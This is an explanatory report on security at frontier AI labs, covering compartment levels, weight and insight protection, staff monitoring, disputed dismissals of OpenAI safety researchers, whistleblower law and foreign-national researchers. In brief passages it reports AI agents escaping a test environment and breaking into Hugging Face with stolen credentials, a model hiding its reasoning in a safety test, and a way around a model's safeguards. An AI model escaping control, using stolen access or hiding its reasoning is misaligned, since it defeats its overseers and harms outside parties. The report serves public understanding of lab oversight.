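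- **Level 4.** Two members of the recipe team must approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her. She needs permission for foreign travel and must disclose relationships that someone could use to put pressure on her. The company reviews her papers and blog posts if they might touch on a secret. Guards may search her bag when she goes home.
- **Level 5.** Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it to her compartment on a storage device. She can't work from home, and may have to live on or next to the site.

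Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to add little burden, and think many labs may already have these measures. Level 3 would noticeably restrict daily work, though defence contractors already follow similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation operates. The lab would need shielded buildings, separate suppliers and, at level 5, staff with government clearances or an equivalent check. Some of this takes years to arrange. There is some precedent for strict measures at a technology company, as DeepSeek reportedly makes its employees hand in their passports, according to The Decoder.

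OpenAI's tents look closest to level 3, because employees need formal permission for named projects. The press accounts don't show whether the company also has the monitoring between compartments that level 3 requires.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about physical security, largely along career lines. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against a foreign state. The pattern is only suggestive, since there were about twenty participants, but a lab that hires from the CIA can expect those hires to argue for shielded rooms. The former officials may be right, since they know what their own agencies could do to an unshielded room. They may also be used to employers with less need to move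 quickly.

### A weight file and a training trick

Suppose a lab has two secrets. One is a one-terabyte file of model weights, which three services load: one for customers, one for the lab's staff and one for further training. The other is a training trick that takes 300 words to explain and that forty researchers discuss every week.

Almost nobody has to read the weight file itself, because researchers can send the model questions while the file stays on a few guarded servers. The lab can encrypt the file, require several people to approve each new copy, and limit how fast data leaves the servers. In RAND's example, a server releases 400 kilobytes an hour, so a thief would need about 285 years to extract a terabyte. Thieves can often shrink a model's weights to a quarter of their size and still have a fairly good model, but extracting the smaller file would take about 71 years. A bribed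 employee who could run any program on the server would face the same limit.

The explanation of the trick is about two kilobytes, so the same server would release it in 18 seconds. An employee wouldn't need the server to share it. Forty people form 780 pairs, and any pair might discuss the trick over lunch.

The table compares how well the main controls protect each secret.

| Control | Weight file | Training trick |
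|---|---|---|
| Storage on a few servers | Strong | Protects code and documents, but not memories |
| Limit on outgoing data | Strong | Almost useless |
| Access list | Strong, because few people need access | Moderate, because forty people do |
| Two-person approval | Strong for making copies | Works for documents, but not for conversations |
| Soundproof rooms without phones | Little effect | Useful during meetings |
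| Training staff to recognise elicitation | Some effect | Among the most useful |
| Hidden markers in copies | Little effect | Can trace a leaked document, but not a retold idea |

The risk of the trick leaking depends mostly on how many people know it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each of them has a 1% chance of giving it away in a given year, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance that at least one does so is about 33% with forty people and about 10% with ten. Cutting the list from forty to ten would reduce the risk by more than two-thirds, but the lab would lose any improvements the other thirty would have thought of.

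Instead of telling fewer people, a lab can sometimes give each group only part of a secret. If a recipe had 40,000 lines in four separable parts, four groups of ten people could each work on one part, and a single leak would reveal only a quarter of it. A 300-word idea is too short to divide usefully, so the lab has to either tell fewer people or accept the risk.

The choice also depends on how long the trick stays valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else finds them or a better method replaces them. If the forty researchers can use the trick to train a better model in that time, sharing it freely may be sensible.

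### What restrictions cost researchers

Compartments slow down collaboration. Chen can get her answer in minutes at level 1, but at level 5 it takes up the time of at least four other people. The questions she never asks may hold research back more, because she can't ask about a recipe she doesn't know exists.

The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about secrecy slowing work at the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Young technicians there ran calculations on mechanical machines without knowing what they were for, and solved three problems in nine months. Then Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them. They began inventing better methods and solved nine problems in the next three months. Feynman told the story decades later, and the technicians would have improved with practice anyway. Los Alamos also shows the risk of openness. Its scientists talked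 quite freely with each other inside the fence, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Teams in separate compartments will also repeat each other's work, especially failed experiments. A successful method tends to spread once the lab uses it in a model, but people hear about failures mostly in conversation, so another team may spend weeks and a lot of computing power repeating one. A lab has good reason to hide its failures from rivals, who would save just as much by knowing about them.

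One of the level 4 measures could waste experiments more directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting a slightly different altered training recipe with each recipient, so that a leaked copy can be traced to that person. A researcher who didn't know about the alteration might run an expensive experiment with the wrong settings.

AI assistants create a newer problem. A coding assistant that can search all of a lab's code may reveal one team's secrets to another when it answers a question. The lab can prevent this by limiting the assistant to the user's permissions. But then the assistant can't tell a researcher that another team has already solved her problem, which may be one of the most useful things it could do.

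These restrictions could hinder safety researchers more than most. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does, and many need direct access to the weights. RAND notes that popular interpretability software breaks its SL3 rules because it gives users full access to the weights. The researchers would have to change their tools or work on the isolated network, where they would compete with engineers for the 50 places. Outside researchers would be worse off, since RAND would bar third parties from the weights.

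Someone who assesses a whole model may also need to know how several teams trained it. For example, a model might start deceiving its users because one team's data interacts with another team's training method. At level 5, nobody working in one of the most sensitive compartments could have access to another, so no single researcher could see both the data and the method. A lab could make an exception for a few safety reviewers, but they would then know more secrets than almost anyone else, which would give foreign intelligence services a strong reason to approach them.

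Recruits may also prefer more open groups. Researchers build their reputations partly on published work, and someone who spends three years in a tent may have little to show the next employer. A university can offer more freedom to publish, but the labs can offer high salaries and far more computing power, so secrecy may put off only some candidates. Those could include people the labs particularly want, such as safety researchers who believe outsiders should be able to check their results.

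### Can access tiers spare most staff?

Labs don't have to apply the strictest rules to everyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2. Its researchers could talk fairly freely within and between the teams that needed to work together, and only a small group working near the weights would face searches and phone bans. RAND thinks that well-designed interfaces can also greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, because most people who use a model never need to read its weights.

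A stricter access tier works well for protecting model weights but much less well for protecting insights. The forty people who know the training trick are also the people most likely to improve it, so putting them in that tier hinders the researchers whose work the lab most needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which makes a ban on working across compartments especially hard to apply to AI.

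Both RAND reports rely on expert judgement, and neither measures how much restricting access hinders research or how many staff tiers would spare. In the 2026 study, experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that security was necessary and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether strong security was worth the expense. The press accounts of OpenAI's tents and Meta's closed building contain no figures on research speed, rejected job offers or departures. A lab could collect some of this data itself, for example by recording how long access requests take and how often two teams run the same experiment.

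Wartime patent secrecy is a rough comparison. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also to have reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. The orders hid inventions from outsiders, while a tent also hides them from colleagues, who are better placed than most outsiders to build on them.

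## How do labs monitor and investigate their own staff, and what happens to dissent?

Access lists such as OpenAI's tents don't stop people from misusing the access they have, so labs also monitor their staff. The resulting records can expose a spy, but also an employee gathering evidence of a danger. OpenAI has at least twice dismissed researchers who had raised concerns about security or safety, both times after investigating a suspected leak. It says the concerns were not the reason in either case.

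### From a log entry to a dismissal

The central log in a SIEM system shows who logged in and from which device, which files they opened or printed, and which doors their badges unlocked. Data-loss tools recognise a sensitive file by its label, particular phrases or a digital fingerprint. They can block an upload or just report it, but they have trouble detecting retyped or photographed material.

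Behaviour analytics software compares each person's activity with their own past activity and with their colleagues'. Suppose a researcher usually opens 20 to 40 documents a week, and one week she opens 90. The software might give her 30 points for that, 20 because many of the documents belong to another team, 15 for working after midnight and 25 for emailing a file to an outside address (these points are invented). If the lab looks into everyone who scores over 70, an investigator will check her records because she scored 90. The score only measures how unusual her week was. She may be leaving for a rival, catching up after a holiday or collecting evidence that a model failed a safety test.

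AI makes close monitoring cheaper. Anthropic expects its insider-risk investigators to use Claude to speed up their cases, Huxiu reports. An investigator can read perhaps a few hundred messages a day and has to choose whose to read. A model could read every message employees send on company systems, and cost would no longer stop a lab that wanted to do this. Huxiu doesn't suggest that Anthropic does.

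US law generally lets employers read what is on company devices and accounts if they have told staff. To read messages in an encrypted app such as Signal on an employee's own phone, the company needs the phone itself and, in practice, the owner's permission. California's rule on asking for private social-media material during misconduct investigations also covers text messages. An employee may agree to such a request because refusing looks suspicious.

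An alert that the investigator can't explain usually leads to an interview, as in the invented case of Marta Kell. Investigators often test the employee's honesty by asking questions they already know the answers to. An employee can therefore lose their job over what they said in the interview, even if the original suspicion was weak.

Managers, HR and lawyers then decide what to do, and they don't need much proof. OpenAI's advertisement for an insider-threat engineer describes the job as "at-will", which is the usual arrangement in California. The company can dismiss an at-will employee without giving a reason. The employee can challenge the dismissal if the real reason was illegal, such as retaliation for a legally protected report, but may have little evidence of it.

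### How government programmes differ

In October 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning's leak, President Obama ordered every federal agency with access to classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat programme. Under standards issued the next year, each agency must put a senior official in charge, train cleared staff to recognise warning signs, and monitor activity on classified networks. The insider-threat team can also use security, counterintelligence and personnel files. Monitoring can include keystrokes, screenshots and the content of emails and chats, which is more than most companies collect. Contractors with clearances have had to run similar programmes since 2016.

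If an agency finds signs that classified information has reached a foreign power, it must tell the FBI immediately. A lab has no such general duty, and OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in.

Agencies must also consult their lawyers and their privacy and civil-liberties officials when they design these programmes. They must train the investigators in privacy law and tell users, through signed agreements and on-screen banners, that the agency may monitor their activity. A national task force assesses whether agencies meet the standards. California companies have to tell employees what personal data they collect, but no outside official routinely reviews how a lab investigates its staff.

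Obama's order also forbids agencies to use the programmes to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Intelligence officers can complain to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can also follow a set procedure to reach the congressional intelligence committees. Reprisals, including the removal of a security clearance, are illegal, and a panel of three inspectors general can review a case. Officers who give classified information to the press have no such protection.

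The government has sometimes failed to keep its search for spies separate from its handling of complaints. In 2014 the inspector general for the intelligence community told Congress that CIA staff doing routine counterintelligence monitoring had collected emails about whistleblower complaints, including messages to congressional staff. The public learned of this only in 2018. The news company McClatchy reported in 2013 that a Pentagon strategy document equated leaking with helping the country's enemies. Former officials who join a lab may therefore have worked under good whistleblower protections but in a culture that treated leakers much like spies.

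### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for alleged leaking, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, co-led the team and had taken part in the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in November 2023.

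Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing model weights or algorithmic insights. He first shared it with colleagues and a few company leaders. Some weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, who then pressed management about security.

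According to Aschenbrenner, the leadership was unhappy that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him a formal warning for it. He said an HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. No record of that conversation is public, and his account alone isn't enough to tell whether the employee was clumsily warning him about how he described Chinese colleagues or refusing to discuss the threat.

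OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner months later. He said a company lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and government involvement, and asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. Investigators had gone through his messages and documents and found that he had sent a brainstorming paper on future safety and security measures to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed sensitive details first. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. It also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he had not at first remembered who he had sent the paper to.

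He said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning for the paper if he had not already sent the board his security memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. She disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the 2023 break-in and told the board about it before he joined.

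That answer leaves open whether the memo influenced the dismissal, since the board could have known about the break-in and still learned something from a memo about wider weaknesses. Both sides agree that he warned the board and that the company accused him of leaking, but they disagree about whether the warning led to the accusation. His account is detailed, but he has an obvious grievance. OpenAI has not published the paper or its investigators' findings, either of which would help outsiders judge.

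### The three dismissals of October 2026

The second case began with a security failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company said a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked the non-profit METR to investigate independently, and METR published its report in late August.

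Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both were trying to preserve "monitorability", the ability of developers to check a model's reasoning for signs of deception or a harmful plan. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a new design might make models more capable while hiding it. On 1 September The Information reported concerns about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, suggesting that someone had talked to a reporter.

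OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, about a month later. News reports on 1 October cited an alleged disclosure of confidential information to an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes the suspected disclosure as a leak of model designs to an outside expert.

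The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Constantin reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that OpenAI examined the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Huxiu attributes the search to OpenAI's security team and reports that the messages were already gone. Neither report explains how OpenAI got access to the phones or whether the researchers agreed freely.

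Using Signal's disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. Signal users often turn them on for all their conversations, and someone at a company that foreign spies are targeting has good reason to. An investigator could fairly ask about the setting, since it would also hide a leak, but can't tell from the missing messages whether the researchers disclosed anything confidential.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the committee that Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, joined in 2024. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source for The Information's article. They argue that they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to get several companies to agree limits on models that people can't monitor.

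The letter gives a different account for each of them. Korbak had to work closely with METR while OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni discussed monitorability with people at other organisations, kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

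Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Wang says OpenAI cited the email account as its reason for dismissing her. Balesni says the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

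OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, which conflicts with what Korbak says the company told him.

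OpenAI has not published the specific violations. It may have good reasons, since details could reveal secrets, invade the former employees' privacy or affect a lawsuit. But it also has not shown outsiders the policies it says were clear. The researchers' account is more specific and easier to check, though they could have left out facts that hurt their case. The letter mentions rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, and the three say OpenAI never raised this with them.

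On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, and the warning reportedly led to no changes. Constantin doesn't report that anyone punished the two employees. Better protection from investigators would not have helped in this case, because dissent can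 also fail when managers have other priorities.

### Four acts that leave the same log entry

Suppose a researcher copies an internal report showing that a model hid its reasoning during a safety test. She might give it to a foreign official, her next employer, a journalist or California's attorney general. A data-loss tool would record the same copy in all four cases, so an investigator has to find out who received it and why. US law treats these four disclosures very differently.

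| Act | Likely consequence | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Spying for a foreign state | Up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage | None |
| Taking secrets to a rival | Civil suit, or up to ten years in prison | None for the secrets, though California protects the right to change jobs |
| Leaking to the press | Dismissal or a suit for breach of contract | Little, except for some information about pay and working conditions |
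| Reporting a danger to an authority | Retaliation is illegal if the report qualifies | Strongest, but with conditions |

A leak to a journalist is seldom criminal theft of a trade secret, because prosecutors must show that the leaker meant to benefit someone economically. The leak may still expose secrets to every foreign intelligence service at once. A lab can reasonably investigate press leaks, but it doesn't need the methods it would use against a spy, and calling the leaker a spy would be wrong.

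Neither OpenAI case fits neatly into these categories. Aschenbrenner sent a paper to three outside researchers, and the later inquiry concerned contacts with METR and Greenblatt. Safety researchers often ask outside experts for help because few people, even inside the lab, understand the problem. These experts aren't rivals, newspapers or public authorities. The law gives little protection to employees who share confidential information with outside experts, even if their only aim is to make a model safer.

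### Which reports the law protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers can't retaliate against them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

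The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

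An employee who sues has to show that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees because the employer usually controls most of the evidence in such cases. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the reporter monthly updates and brief their directors every quarter.

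SB 53 leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who runs servers and has no safety duties. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law. They can report to government, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate. The law doesn't protect reports about a dangerous practice that no law forbids, and few rules are specific to AI.

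The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in May 2025, would cover more. It would protect reports made to federal officials, Congress or within the company about dangers to public safety or national security, even where nobody had broken a law. It would also cover security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology, which is almost exactly what Aschenbrenner says he warned the board about.

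Existing law limits confidentiality agreements. A 2016 federal law protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission prohibits companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it about possible violations of securities law. Neither rule allows an employee to send the same documents to a newspaper.

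In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreement. Aschenbrenner says he gave up shares worth close to a million dollars because he wouldn't sign. Such agreements can discourage criticism more effectively than investigators can, without the company having to suspect anyone first.

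SB 53 was not yet in force at the time of the 2024 case. If it had been, Aschenbrenner would have had to show that safety risks were part of his job and that weak security created a catastrophic danger. The board was a plausible recipient for such a report, but the three researchers who received his other paper were not. In the 2026 case, Korbak and Balesni probably had jobs that the law covers. What they told managers could qualify for protection, but METR and Redwood Research are not among the recipients the law lists. OpenAI could therefore lawfully punish an unauthorised disclosure to either organisation, as long as that wasn't a pretext for punishing a protected report.

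### Would former intelligence officers discourage warnings?

Critics of the hiring can make a strong argument that counterintelligence training could lead an investigator to suspect a researcher who is preparing to report a danger. Counterintelligence officers learn to look for grievances, private contacts with outsiders, encrypted messages and interest in documents outside someone's job, and such a researcher may show all of these signs. An investigator used to the clearance system's rule on doubtful cases may also resolve any doubt against the researcher.

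A few dismissals could be enough to silence many people. Shares make up a large part of pay at the labs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a researcher would lose $2 million of shares if the company fired her, and she thinks that giving a warning carries a 5% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss is $100,000, while the benefit of a safer model goes mostly to other people. If she doesn't know which warnings could get her fired, she may put the risk higher and say nothing.

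Korbak and colleagues make much the same argument from experience in their 2026 letter. They write that abrupt dismissals are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They add that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on the pace of AI development, so disagreement was evidently common before the dismissals. A count of internal safety reports before and after October would be better evidence than either the letter or the petition, but nobody has published one.

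The two cases are weaker evidence about former intelligence officers in particular, because the public accounts don't include the investigators' earlier careers. Aschenbrenner says a lawyer questioned him, and Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. Companies can also overreact to leaks when no former intelligence officers are involved. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard admitted that its investigators had impersonated directors and journalists to get their phone records while looking for a leak from its board.

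A counterintelligence officer might even have helped Aschenbrenner in 2023. He says HR dismissed his memo's warning about Chinese espionage as racist. An officer who had spent a career on Chinese intelligence cases would probably have taken an interest in the memo, and might have separated the threat from any careless wording about Chinese people. But the same officer might have judged Aschenbrenner more harshly for the paper he later sent to outsiders. How hiring such officers affects dissent may therefore depend on whether the dissenter wants more secrecy or less.

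### Clear rules and independent channels

The usual reply to the critics is that a lab can protect both its secrets and the people who raise concerns if it writes clear rules and gives staff someone independent to talk to. The rules would list which outside organisations a team may work with, what it may share and who can approve exceptions. Korbak, Wang and Balesni ask OpenAI for similar rules so that employees don't have to guess what is allowed. Security staff should want this too, because investigators can spot real violations more easily when honest people know the rules.

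Better rules might have prevented the dispute over Aschenbrenner's brainstorming paper. A named reviewer could have checked it in an hour and either removed the line about 2027 or told him not to send it. But rules about documents would not have addressed his main complaint. He says he received a formal warning for raising a security concern with the board, the most senior channel in the company. An independent channel would have helped only if management couldn't punish him for using it.

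The 2026 case supports the argument for clear rules more strongly. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but according to the letter, it was still writing policies for the Hugging Face investigation. A short written agreement on what Korbak could tell METR would probably have settled that part of the dispute. It would have helped less with the conversations with Greenblatt, who wasn't the appointed auditor. A clear rule might well have forbidden those, leaving the researchers to choose between asking permission and staying silent.

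Independent channels fared worse. OpenAI itself brought in METR, an outside body, and then dismissed the employee who dealt with it most closely. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissal, the next person in that job may share as little as possible with METR. The three asked the company to keep Altman's 12 September public promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. This access would be safer for staff if evaluators could request records directly, because no single employee would have to decide what to hand over.

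A lab could copy parts of the government system to strengthen both remedies. It could require approval from someone outside the security team before investigators read messages about a safety complaint. A different person could decide on dismissal and give written reasons, and the employee could appeal to a director who had no part in the case. This would slow investigations, which could be harmful if the suspect really were a spy. To limit that risk, the lab could suspend the suspect's access immediately and take longer to decide on dismissal.

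An employee could also misuse such a channel by claiming to prepare a safety report while collecting documents for a rival. The lab can reduce that risk by letting people describe a problem first and having the recipient obtain the evidence. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel, but if an employee writes a report on a work laptop, the lab's monitoring logs may reveal who wrote it. To protect anonymity, the lab would need to let people report from their own devices and forbid its investigators from trying to identify them.

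## What does tighter security mean for foreign-national researchers?

Many of the people who build frontier models in the United States were born abroad, and some are still citizens of countries whose spies the labs fear. US law gives the labs little freedom to treat these researchers differently. The government has more freedom to do so. In June 2026, it made Anthropic keep its own foreign employees away from two of its newest models, a restriction that lasted about two weeks.

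### How many researchers come from abroad

The labs don't publish their staff's citizenship, so most figures describe the wider field. About 70% of the leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a CSET estimate cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The share of foreign nationals must be lower, because many of these researchers have become US citizens.

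The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for their origin. In 2022, 38% of the top researchers working at US institutions had earned that degree in China and 37% in the United States, up from 27% and 31% in 2019. Just Security gives the same 38% figure for authors at the 2024 conference and others like it, wherever they work, so it may have used a newer edition of the study or confused two groups. The method counts only people who publish, and much of the labs' work is unpublished.

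The best evidence from inside a lab is a Meta memo of June 2025 listing the first 11 researchers hired for its Superintelligence Lab. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, The New York Times reported. The group is tiny and was chosen for exceptional ability, but these are also the people who know the most valuable secrets.

Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

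### What an employer may refuse

Three invented researchers show how the rules work. Wen is a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident whose parents live in Chengdu. Mark is a US citizen who owes $90,000. Anke is a German who works in California on a temporary visa.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. A lab that advertised an ordinary research job as "US citizens only" would break the law by excluding Wen. But she would lose this protection if she didn't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. She has a reason to delay, because China doesn't allow dual citizenship and as a US citizen she would need a visa to visit her parents. The Act doesn't protect Anke in the same way because she is on a temporary visa, and a lab can decline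 to sponsor her.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. A lab can legally refuse to sponsor visas for anyone, but if it sponsored Germans and turned away Chinese applicants, those applicants could claim national-origin discrimination. A screen that never mentions nationality can also be illegal if it mostly excludes people from one country and the employer can't show that the job requires it.

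Employers can demand citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, but not just because they consider a job sensitive. OpenAI can therefore insist on it for staff who handle classified work for government customers.

The Justice Department has accused some companies of breaking these rules while trying to obey export law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that it had wrongly told refugees and people with asylum that export rules prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025, after the change of administration, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

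### Deemed exports

Export law distinguishes between nationalities. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, this counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Suppose an engineer from China on a work visa needs the design files for an advanced chip. The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send those files to China. Anke might be able to see the same files without a licence, because exceptions cover nationals of many partner countries. No comparable exception covers China, as Just Security notes. Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives.

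Wen doesn't need a licence, because the rules exempt permanent residents. The Commerce Department also goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it would treat a Chinese-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Export law was designed to control where technology goes, and it does little to identify people whose relatives a foreign government could threaten.

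Most research on language models falls outside the list of technologies that need a licence, and published research is exempt. It is harder to judge whether work on unreleased models needs one. Just Security gives the example of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon: the model's answers might be controlled information, and the lab would then have released them to whoever ran the test. Military technology is covered by separate, stricter rules, under which the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A lab might have to exclude its Chinese employees from such tests, though not from working with the model in general.

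Chipmakers and defence contractors handle these problems with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see which technology and under what conditions. Just Security recommends that labs adopt such plans and also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. A record of opened files would not show information that an employee got from a model.

### The rule on model weights and the order to Anthropic

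In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models to most countries. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It was still not enforcing it at the end of June 2026, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

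No general rule on weights is therefore in force, but the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026, requiring a licence to give any foreign national, in any country, access to the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

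The government does not appear to have suspected Anthropic's foreign staff of anything. According to Mayer Brown, the order followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that could give users dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had seen evidence only of a narrow weakness that exposed minor, already known software flaws. The foreign employees lost access because the government used export law, which restricts access by nationality, to deal with misuse.

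On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5 but didn't mention Fable 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

The order's legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. If the department's reading holds, companies that use a controlled model might also need to keep it from their own foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The labs could hardly operate under a permanent version of the order. Semafor's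 *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* said that so many foreigners work on frontier models that developing them might become illegal.

### What officials want from the labs

About six weeks before the order, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of those had access to model weights, and which jobs, if any, were closed to them. The letter (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026) cites an April 2025 report that China's main civilian intelligence service targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and pressures those with family or money in China. It also cites the conviction of the Google engineer Linwei Ding, whom a judge acquitted of economic espionage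 four months later. In July, Just Security wrote that no company-level figures on Chinese staff were public.

Administration officials have considered going further and banning foreign employees from using frontier models at US labs, but industry objections kept the ban out of the executive order of June 2026, according to The Information, as cited by Just Security. After the Anthropic order, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leading in AI meant hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays his message, also from The Information. OpenAI has a commercial interest in hiring freely, but it and Google had stepped up screening of new and existing staff over fears of Chinese espionage, CTech reported, citing the Financial Times.

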